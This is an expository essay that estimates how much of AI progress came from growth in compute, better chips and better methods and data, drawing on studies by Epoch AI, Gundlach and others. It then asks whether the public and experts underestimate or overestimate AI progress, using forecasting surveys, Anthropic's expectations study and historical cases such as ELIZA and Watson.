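| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | ×1.41 | 27% |
| More chips | ×1.69 | 41% |
| Longer training | ×1.53 | 33% |

The two calculations measure different things, since a chip that is twice as fast but costs twice as much is no better per dollar. In both, the contribution of better chips is still about a quarter, similar to the share for Deep Blue.

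Longer training can't keep contributing a third, because developers are largely committed to the methods and chips they have when a run starts. Starting later would let them use better ones and still finish on the same date. If better methods and chips together make a day of training g times as productive each year, the best length for a run with a fixed end date is 1/ln(g) years. Epoch AI assumes a threefold yearly gain from methods and a 1.35-fold gain from chips, so g is 4.05 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. It expects the leading developers to reach about nine months around 2027. After that, they would have to buy even more chips to keep compute growing at the same rate.

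*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) finds that the total computing capacity of the United States, by contrast, grew almost entirely because computing became cheaper. AI's compute grew faster because companies also moved money into it. Nvidia's revenue equalled 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022.

### A first split between compute and methods

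Comparing compute with methods requires a test that both old and new language models have taken. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used the ability to predict the next word in standard collections of text, including Wikipedia articles. They gathered results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and started from an existing formula for a model's prediction error, or loss:

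loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of adjustable numbers (parameters) in the model and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods have the same effect as increasing N and D each year, so a model of a given size behaves like a somewhat larger one from the year before.

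By one estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3). If that rate held from 2014 to 2023, better methods helped as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Actual compute grew about a million-fold over the same years.

Compute grew by a factor of a million, or 10⁶, and better methods contributed a factor of 22,000, or about 10^4.3. On a logarithmic scale, compute therefore accounts for 58% of the combined growth and methods for 42%. By some accounts, compute grew ten-million-fold over the period, which would make the split 62% to 38%.

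Ho and colleagues warn against relying on the 22,000-fold figure. It comes from assuming that a yearly rate held for nine years, and nobody has observed even a 10,000-fold gain. The newer models in the data also tended to have both better methods and more compute, so the effects of the two are hard to separate, as they were with chess ratings.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho revisited the 2024 study's estimate. The study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at METR, argued that this assumption could have made progress look up to nine times as fast as it was. Ho called the criticism potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

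Ho and colleagues also divided the credit using Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages how much each factor adds across every order in which the improvements could have happened. By this method, larger models and more data accounted for 60 to 95% of the reduction in error.

The share of progress that came from new methods shrank over time. New methods accounted for 41% of the improvement between a simple 2012 network and a better one from 2016, but only 7% between a 2018 model and GPT-3. Methods may have been improving as fast as before, and their share may have fallen because developers were increasing compute much more quickly by then.

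### Most new methods gave small gains

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models, replacing modern components with older ones, and measured how much more compute the models then needed to reach the same loss.

Such a test measures a compute-equivalent gain, f. If the old method reaches a given loss with compute C, the new method reaches it with C/f. Ho and colleagues had assumed that the yearly gain from methods was the same for small and large models, but Gundlach and colleagues allowed f to change with C.

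Most of the tested changes gave less than a 2-fold gain on their own. Together, the changes gave a 7.9-fold gain, including the move from an older type of network to the modern one. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold gain, so some of the changes probably solve the same problems.

Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for three things they hadn't tested: better training data (about 3), better ways of splitting text into tokens (about 1.6), and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token (about 2). The total came to 76, which is 290 times smaller than 22,000.

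### The transformer's advantage grows with compute

Much of the missing gain could come from methods that help large models more than small ones. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, the networks that most language researchers used before transformers appeared in 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and stores what it remembers in a fixed-size memory, while a transformer can look back directly at any earlier token in its context window.

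Experiments compared LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to about 20 million parameters for LSTMs and 29 million for transformers. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. By contrast, a transformer with 2017 components improved with compute at almost the same rate as a modern one.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² operations, which they took as typical of notable models in 2023. The rows multiply to slightly more than the total because of rounding.

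| Change | Compute-equivalent gain in 2023 | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The second row describes the correction of a mistake. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to put most of their extra compute into larger models and relatively little into more training text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers training a model called Chinchilla found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. Following the older advice wastes little compute when a model is small, but more as models get larger.

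These two changes account for 88% of the total, and both are scale-dependent. Their value came from combining only a few good ideas with a lot of compute.

This can make an old invention look like continuing progress. Suppose a developer trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year, changing only the amount of compute. Its compute-equivalent gain would grow by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stay at 2 relative to an ordinary transformer. A researcher who used the LSTM as the baseline would report rapid algorithmic progress even if nobody had invented anything new.

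### What share is left for hardware?

The estimates from Gundlach and colleagues also show why no single split between compute and methods is correct. The new methods were worth a factor of about 20 at about 10¹⁶ operations, but 3,360 with roughly a million times as much compute. As with Rebel and Stockfish, the split depends on which change we count first.

If we add the methods first, on the small computer, they account for 14% of the combined gain and compute for 86%. If we add the compute first, methods account for 37% and compute for 63%. About a quarter of the growth in compute came from better chips and the rest from more spending, so better chips account for roughly 16 to 22% of the progress and spending for 47 to 65%.

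These figures are rough. The estimate of a quarter comes mostly from the years after 2018, and Carey's range for earlier years goes down to 8%. The calculation covers the main training, in which a model learns to predict text, but not the later training that turned GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT or the extra compute that reasoning models use while running. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models improved performance as much as about ten times the training compute would have, but made the models more expensive to run.

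The largest uncertainty comes from extending the trend to 2023. According to Epoch AI, the LSTMs in the experiment used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude. Kaplan's advice was wrong partly because it relied on small models, and this estimate could be wrong for the same reason. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap.

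The total has changed a great deal between versions of the study. According to Epoch AI, an earlier version found a gain of over 20,000-fold for a training run about eight times as large. That nearly matched the 22,000-fold gain from Ho and colleagues, but the revised total is 6.5 times smaller. The finding that two changes supplied most of the gain is more robust, since it held when Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the LSTM and transformer trends 25% larger or smaller.

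We can't tell from existing models whether gains from methods grow with compute. Ho and colleagues put models on a common scale in 2025 but had too little data to test this.

### Better methods or better data?

Growth in computing power can't explain all the progress of language models. Anson Ho noted in February 2026 that their capabilities had risen over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Ho thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

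In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach used a public competition to see how fast methods improve when the data and model size stay fixed. Entrants in the NanoGPT speedrun try to train a small model, with about 124 million parameters, to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia chips. Using the competition and older records, Gundlach estimated that the compute needed to train a model of this kind fell 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2026, barely faster than chip performance per dollar improved.

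Over seven years, this comes to a factor of about 30. Including changes in the training data raises the factor to about 300, or 2.2-fold a year. The extra factor of 10 is uncertain because OpenAI never published full details of how it trained GPT-2, the 2019 model in the comparison.

"Data" here covers both the quality of the text and how much of it is used. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text ten times or more, which teaches a model less than new text would. Gundlach suspects that much of the gain came from avoiding such repetition and using the right amount of text. Better text alone may have contributed a factor of only 2 to 4.

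*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares changes to models since GPT-2 with changes to their training text. GPT-2 learned mostly from about 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. Newer collections draw on the whole web, and their makers train a separate program to predict which pages will improve a model. Patel and Han warn that it would be naive to conclude from their result that work on the models themselves hardly mattered.

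Gains from better data come partly from compute, because developers have to run a program to choose the pages. Some developers also have a large model write training text for a smaller one. If a study counts only the compute used to train the smaller model, the larger model's contribution is counted as an improvement in method.

The share of progress that comes from computing power may also be changing. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge writes that from 2022 to 2024 developers largely scaled up what they had, and that model design has changed more since then, with some of the changes coming from DeepSeek.

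### The Bitter Lesson

In "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods that use more compute have repeatedly beaten methods built on human expertise, ultimately because computing keeps getting cheaper. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each, researchers had tried to build their own understanding of the problem into the program. This helped at first, but then progress stalled, and the breakthrough came from search or learning on a much larger scale. Researchers found the lesson bitter because it made much of their work unnecessary.

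Rodney Brooks replied within days in "A Better Lesson", arguing that human ingenuity was still needed, but in different places. A convolutional network can recognise an object anywhere in a picture because a person designed it to. People also have to choose a network's structure for each problem and collect the data, often labelling it by hand. Brooks added that chips were no longer improving as they once had, that new kinds of chip need human designers too, and that a fair comparison would count all of this work.

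The transformer supports both of them. It gained more from compute than any other change Gundlach and colleagues tested, and it is a general method with little built-in knowledge of grammar. But someone had to invent it, because training an LSTM with more compute would not have produced it. The mistake about balancing model size and data shows that people can also waste compute until they understand how to use it.

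Sutton was less right about where the compute would come from. For language models, growing budgets contributed about three times as much to the growth in training compute as better chips did. If spending stopped growing and training runs stayed the same length, training compute would grow by a factor of about 1.4 or 1.5 a year instead of five. General methods could still come out ahead, but it would take longer.

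Douglas and Verstyuk tried to measure how much researchers contribute. They assumed that

output = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

where K is computing capacity, L is the number of people in relevant jobs, and A covers everything else. The exponents come from the share of income that research organisations spend on pay, about 80%. Doubling the number of computers then adds only 15% to output, and it takes five doublings to double it. This fits the finding that papers and patents doubled about every ten years while computing capacity doubled every two.

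The formula fits AI performance less well. By Douglas and Verstyuk's measure, benchmark results doubled every 2.5 to 3 years. The exponents probably don't suit today's AI companies either, because these companies spend a much larger share of their money on chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training a model. By the same accounting, the exponent for people would be about 0.33 instead of 0.8.

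Researchers also need compute to find better methods. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into the final training of its models. The rest went into experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model. A study that compares only final training runs would credit the results of those experiments to better methods rather than to compute.

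### Did growing compute shape the methods?

Scale-dependent gains might say more about what researchers were looking for than about what was possible. Cunningham and colleagues start from the usual assumption that a model's capability is the quality of its methods, A, multiplied by its training compute, T. They contrast it with an extreme alternative:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here min(A, T) means the smaller of A and T. Suppose A is 100 and T is 10, so capability is 10 × 10 = 100. Doubling A changes nothing, because the developer doesn't have enough compute to use the better methods. Doubling T raises capability to 20 × 20 = 400. If AI worked like this, progress would eventually stop without more compute, however clever the researchers were.

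Cunningham and colleagues write that Gundlach and colleagues show "conclusively" that past methods favoured large models. "Conclusively" is too strong for an extrapolation from small models, but the claim is plausible. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers knew they would soon have much more compute, and so had every incentive to look for methods that would work at a larger scale rather than methods that would make the most of a small computer.

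If compute had stopped growing, researchers might have found other methods that worked better with the compute they had. Cunningham and colleagues point out that university laboratories already do this to some extent. So even if growth in compute was responsible for 86% of past progress, progress without that growth would not necessarily have been 86% slower.

### What happens when chips are scarce?

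Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, which offers a partial test of how much progress depends on computing power. DeepSeek trained V3, the model whose low cost later alarmed investors, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia had designed with slower connections between chips to comply with the rules.

DeepSeek's engineers designed V3 to save compute and memory. Its mixture-of-experts design uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The model does much of its arithmetic with less precise numbers, which take less work to multiply, and it compresses what it stores about earlier parts of a text. DeepSeek's R1 then came close to OpenAI's o1 within months, with less training compute.

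This is consistent with compute mattering a great deal, though many people took it as evidence that compute mattered less than they had thought. A developer with far fewer chips should not be very far behind. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. If the leader's training compute grows fivefold a year and its methods improve three- to tenfold, the combined growth is 15- to 50-fold a year. A developer with equally good methods but only 7% of the leader's training compute, a 14-fold shortage, would then be 8 to 12 months behind.

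Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. That is slightly less than the calculated lag, but one data centre is a poor measure of a whole country's training compute, and Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad. The comparison shows only that compute could play a large role even though Chinese companies have achieved good results with fewer chips.

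Catching up also takes less compute than leading. A follower knows which approach worked and can train its own model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Anson Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. The 3% doesn't include the compute used to train the larger model. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from, so it can't save compute this way.

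The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, found in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. The older data of Ho and colleagues showed a drop of about threefold a year. MIRI's figure includes later training as well as the main run, which explains some of the difference. Trend lines fitted to so few models can also give absurd results. GPT-5 roughly matched xAI's Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall more than 200-million-fold in a year.

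Chinese developers have less income from AI as well as fewer chips. Epoch AI's *Anson Ho* page summarises a report that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Even with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips, the Chinese companies might have bought fewer than those two did.

DeepSeek's good methods couldn't easily make up for hardware that was unreliable for training. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the company had tried to train its next model on Huawei's processors, run into persistent technical problems, and gone back to Nvidia's for training, while still using Huawei's to run the model.

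V3's design offers some support for the idea that a shortage of chips leads researchers to different methods. But Google researchers developed mixture-of-experts language models years before the export limits, when they had plenty of chips, and American companies use similar techniques to save money. Chinese developers can also borrow methods that others found with far more compute. A shortage that affected every developer for several years would test the idea better, because no developer could copy a rival with more chips.

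## Does the public underestimate AI progress or overestimate it?

Over the past two years, most people who follow AI underestimated its progress, and the public underestimated it even more, even though the compute used to train language models has grown at a fairly steady rate since 2020. But those forecasts were mainly about mathematics and programming. Many people may be overestimating AI's effect on jobs and the economy.

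### Three beliefs that polls mix

People have beliefs about what AI can do now, how fast it is improving and what it will change, and they can be right about one and wrong about the others. For example, a person can think that chatbots are unreliable, that they are improving quickly, and that they will put millions of people out of work. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, call AI "underwhelming in daily use" but find its direction terrifying.

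Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. But "too fast" is a judgement about whether the speed is good, and someone who thinks AI has barely improved could still want it to slow down. About three quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans said "too fast", but the parties probably disagree more about what to do about AI than about how quickly it is improving.

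### Most recent forecasts were too low

Forecasts with a number and a date are easier to check. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a monthly survey that collects such forecasts from 339 experts from universities, AI companies and policy organisations. The survey also includes members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record of predicting world events.

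In 2025 the panel predicted the best score AI would reach by 2030 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. The median forecast was 75% among experts and 50% among the public. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. AI passed both forecasts more than three years early.

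The record was hard to extrapolate in 2025 because o3 had raised it from 2% to about 25% in December 2024. An S-curve drawn from 2% through the score at the end of 2025 reaches about 89% in September 2026, while one that starts from o3's score reaches a little over 50%. Todd, whose own forecasts were also too low, attributes the low forecasts to not knowing in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last, and to not appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% can be as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

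LEAP's forecasts of task length became outdated even faster. They used a stricter version of METR's time horizon, in which a model has to succeed 80% of the time instead of half. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3 hours among the public, 3.4 among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

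The groups differed more about when a model would manage eight-hour tasks. Superforecasters said 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2037. Going from 3.1 to 8 hours takes about 1.4 doublings. The usual version of the time horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-3 and GPT-5. At that pace a model would reach eight hours around the end of 2026, or in the second half of 2027 with one doubling a year. The public's answer implies that each doubling takes about eight years.

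The largest error concerned famous mathematics problems. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences. According to Todd, the survey took place in December 2024, and the median researcher expected AI to solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem in about 2054. OpenAI announced in September 2026, about 28 years before that date, that its AI had settled one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. A computer-checked proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November. LEAP's experts had come closer, giving a median probability of 60% that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%.

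AI researchers' forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded, so the exact year deserves little weight. In the 2023 edition of the survey, they gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They gave the same odds for machines being able to do every occupation by 2116, although an occupation is largely a collection of tasks.

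One early success also can't prove that a probability was wrong. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027, and things with a 7% chance do sometimes happen. Several errors in the same direction are stronger evidence, but these were not independent. The mathematics, programming and task-length forecasts all depended on whether the faster progress that began with reasoning models would continue, so people may have made one large mistake rather than many separate ones. These forecasts were also about tasks with answers that a computer can check, where progress has been unusually fast.

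According to Todd, company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Predicting six months for something that takes 18 is more than slightly optimistic, and it is too early to judge the leaders' boldest predictions. Murphy and colleagues report that the leaders of frontier laboratories expected human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

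### One group of forecasters did well

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025. Most had found the survey through an AI newsletter or social media. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The figures in brackets are scores that some respondents could have seen after OpenAI announced o3.

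| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% (72%) | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24%) | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
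| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters were close on most of the benchmarks, so the pace of progress in 2025 was fairly predictable. Those who expected superhuman AI after 2030 predicted the benchmarks slightly more accurately than those who expected it sooner, though the difference could be due to chance.

They predicted revenue and public opinion less accurately than benchmark results. The revenue figure the survey gave them was several months old, which explains part of their error. But even tripling the correct figure, $6.4 billion, would have given only $19 billion. They also greatly overestimated how many Americans would come to see technology as the country's main problem. The AP-NORC result from the following year doesn't contradict this, because people who say AI is moving too fast when asked may still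 worry more about prices or crime.

Good forecasts one year also didn't guarantee good forecasts the next. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reviews their January predictions. By early March, the prediction for task length already seemed clearly too low.

### What the public expects by 2030

Anthropic's study *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 39% of American adults and 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, the polling company Morning Consult questioned 10,980 adults online in August 2026, and Anthropic polled 1,334 employees in the same month.

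Anthropic's staff can use models that the company hasn't released, so they may know more than the public. But they aren't neutral, because they chose to work at an AI company and many of them will gain financially if AI advances quickly. The two surveys also differed. Members of the public could answer "don't know", which 12–21% did on some questions, and Sacher and colleagues left those answers out. Staff could skip a question but couldn't answer "don't know".

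Nobody can score these answers until 2030, but 39% already looks low. By November, OpenAI had announced its Navier–Stokes result and Alpöge had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so one could still argue that AI hasn't made a Nobel-level discovery in science.

The answers about work differ just as much. American workers thought on average that AI would be able to do 28% of their work by 2030, while Anthropic's staff said 75%. But each group was describing its own work, and many people at Anthropic write software, which AI does unusually well. A nurse or a roofer could give a much lower figure and be right. The staff also reported larger time savings from AI, with 59% saying that it cut the time for a well-suited task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of the adults who use AI at work.

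In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. So the two groups seem to disagree about how capable AI will become rather than about how the labour market works.

Academics outside the AI companies also expect more than the public does. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared how 119 academics and members of the public rated 71 statements about AI's future. The academics considered the developments more likely, less risky and more beneficial. Pew Research Center (2025) likewise found American AI experts far more positive than other adults. The scored forecasts give some reason to trust experts over the public on what AI will be able to do, but no comparable record shows that experts are better at judging whether people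 will benefit.

### Do people know what AI can do now?

The public and Anthropic's staff largely agreed about what AI can do today but gave very different answers for 2030. According to Park, the survey listed eight tasks, from writing a routine email to making a Nobel-level discovery, and asked when AI could do each as well as a skilled professional.

One possible reason is that most Americans have now used AI. Rainie and Anderson (2026) found in *Human Purpose in Peril* that 65% of adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. People can try today's models, but they have to infer how fast the models are improving, which is hard to notice from everyday questions.

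The public can agree with Anthropic's staff and still be wrong. Anthropic also surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025. oracore.dev's *Anthropic’s survey turns AI anxiety into policy* says that 75% of them judged AI at least as good as people at research, and 44% said the same of service and support. We can't tell whether 75% is too high or too low without a definition of "research" and a test of how well AI does it. Many respondents may have meant looking things up, not working in a laboratory.

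A quiz with right answers would be more useful. In December 2022, Pew quizzed Americans on six everyday uses of AI, and 30% identified all six. But the quiz tested whether people knew where companies use AI, such as in product recommendations, not what AI can do. A better quiz would ask whether a given model can complete specific tasks, and the pollster would run the model to get the answers.

People can also overestimate a machine. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. If someone mentioned being unhappy, its reply might be a question about why, though it had no representation of unhappiness. Weizenbaum later wrote that brief contact with the program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The tendency to read understanding into a program's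 words is now called the ELIZA effect.

The evidence from ELIZA is weaker than the program's fame suggests, because much of it comes from Weizenbaum's own stories. The sociologist Sherry Turkle observed that many users avoided questions that would confuse the program, as though they wanted to keep up the illusion. Weizenbaum's daughter Miriam thought he had missed how much some users needed to express their feelings. Someone can confide in a program, as in a diary, without believing that it understands.

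The ELIZA effect leads people to overrate what a system can do now, and the AI effect leads them to discount that ability once they are used to it. Neither is much evidence of whether people misjudge the rate of progress. Someone who thought ELIZA understood them in 1966 might even have underestimated the improvement over the next sixty years.

### When claims ran ahead of the technology

Developers have overestimated AI progress several times, the opposite of the mistake LEAP's experts made. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to sort images into two categories. According to The Conversation, the New York Times quoted the US Navy as expecting it to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". In the demonstration, a computer only learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right, after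 about 50 tries.

The Navy was wrong mainly about the timing. Neural networks now write, talk and recognise images, but this took half a century or more and vastly more compute. The newspaper printed the story deep inside the issue, and the perceptron became a famous case of hype only later, so the story is weak evidence of what the public believed in 1958. The claim came from the machine's sponsor, much as Moravec's early forecasts of human-level machines came from a roboticist.

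IBM's Watson is a better example of a public milestone that misled people. The day after Watson's *Jeopardy!* win aired in February 2011, IBM announced a project to bring it into medicine. The MD Anderson cancer centre in Texas then spent $62 million on a Watson system for recommending treatments, according to a University of Texas audit, and never put it into clinical use. In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described unsafe and incorrect recommendations from another Watson cancer product. IBM agreed to sell most of its Watson Health business in 2022.

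Watson's *Jeopardy!* win was a real achievement, but it was poor evidence of how well Watson would do in medicine. A *Jeopardy!* clue has one short answer, which someone has usually already written down, whereas a cancer patient's records may be incomplete or contradictory, and good doctors can disagree about the treatment. A quiz champion can also get one answer in ten wrong and still win, but the same error rate in cancer treatment could harm patients.

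Driverless cars also disappointed people after the successes of the 2000s, and as with the perceptron, the promises were much too early but not completely wrong. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for ride services by 2021, and in 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither happened, but other companies' driverless taxis did reach the public. In 2025 the median LEAP expert expected autonomous vehicles to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030.

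In all of these cases a machine succeeded at a narrow task and people assumed that machines would soon do harder ones. The recent forecasting errors mostly concerned benchmarks and well-defined problems. So people can underestimate how soon AI will pass the next test and still overestimate how much that will change outside the test.

### Small effects on jobs and growth, so far

Todd and most LEAP forecasters expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now, and Todd writes that there have been none. The public seems to expect larger effects. Sacher and colleagues used an economic model to calculate the growth that people's answers implied for 2030. According to Park, the median was 5.4% for American adults and 17.1% for Anthropic's staff. American GDP has mostly grown by 2 to 3% a year recently, so even the public's answers imply about double the usual growth.

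The 5.4% figure comes from Anthropic's model, which combines beliefs about abilities, adoption and time saved, so the typical American doesn't necessarily predict that number. It also covers only the 3,259 adults who answered all the necessary questions. But it agrees in one respect with the survey in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026), which polled over 7,300 adults and found that they expected AI to help the economy grow but not to create jobs.

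The effects on employment may be easy to miss, because a slowdown in hiring attracts less news coverage than mass layoffs and changes the total number of jobs more gradually. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, who described few layoffs but less hiring. These companies are Anthropic's customers, not a representative sample. Murphy and colleagues also cite evidence of declining entry-level hiring in occupations highly exposed to AI, although they describe the overall employment effects as small.

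Murphy and colleagues quote the economist Jason Furman's estimate that the AI boom accounted for roughly half of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025. That growth came largely from spending on computing equipment and software, so it doesn't show that AI had made workers in other industries more productive.

Slow adoption explains part of the delay between new AI abilities and their economic effects. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) notes that adoption is often slower than people in the technology industry predict. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* compares how many American firms expected to use AI with how many did between 2023 and 2026. Use grew more slowly than the firms expected at first, then briefly faster, and recently at about the expected rate.

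The boldest economic claims about AI are still unsettled. In *Closing the AI Hype Gap*, Hamel and Zanini (2026) complain of relentless predictions that AI will eliminate half the workforce within a decade and raise productivity more than anything since the Industrial Revolution. Small effects by 2026 are evidence against the fastest versions of these predictions, but weaker evidence about 2035, because many of the relevant abilities are less than two years old and companies need time to reorganise around them.

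### Do milestones cause these errors?

Milestones can't explain all the underestimates. LEAP's experts and superforecasters guessed too low even though some of them follow benchmarks closely. Todd attributes the errors to uncertainty about a trend and the habit of thinking in percentage points, neither of which depends on headlines.

Watson offers better evidence that a milestone can cause an overestimate. IBM had been improving the system for years, but hospitals and journalists took IBM's medical plans for it more seriously after seeing it win on television in 2011. IBM's marketing might have misled them even without the win, though, and we can't test that.

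Morning Consult happened to repeat Anthropic's survey with 7,613 adults on 17–24 September 2026, just after OpenAI had announced its Navier–Stokes result. Park reports that the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%, the largest change on any question. With samples this large, a five-point rise is unlikely to be chance. The economic growth implied by the median person's answers barely changed, from 5.4% to 5.6%. This is what one would expect if people had heard about a scientific success and changed their minds about science but not about the economy.

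By contrast, the public's view barely changed over nine months without such a famous success. LEAP asked the same people in mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards rate 7 and electricity rates 8. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the average rose by 0.39 among superforecasters and 0.20 among experts, but by only 0.07 among the public. Perhaps gradual progress is enough to change specialists' views, while the public's views change only after a milestone.

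The comparison is suggestive at best, because the two surveys asked different questions of different people. Expectations could also have risen because of other AI news in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown. If the Navier–Stokes result did raise expectations, it probably made them more accurate, since the public had been guessing too low.

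An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could randomly assign people to read about a milestone, study a chart of gradual progress over the same period, or read about something unrelated. Everyone would then make forecasts that could be checked within a year, some about benchmarks and some about hiring or sales. If milestones cause errors, people who read about one should do worse than those who saw the chart, probably by expecting too much outside the task the machine had mastered. Pollsters could also survey new samples every day before and after a real milestone, asking people whether they had heard of it. If the milestone itself changed people's minds, expectations should rise within days among those who had heard of it and stay the same among the rest.
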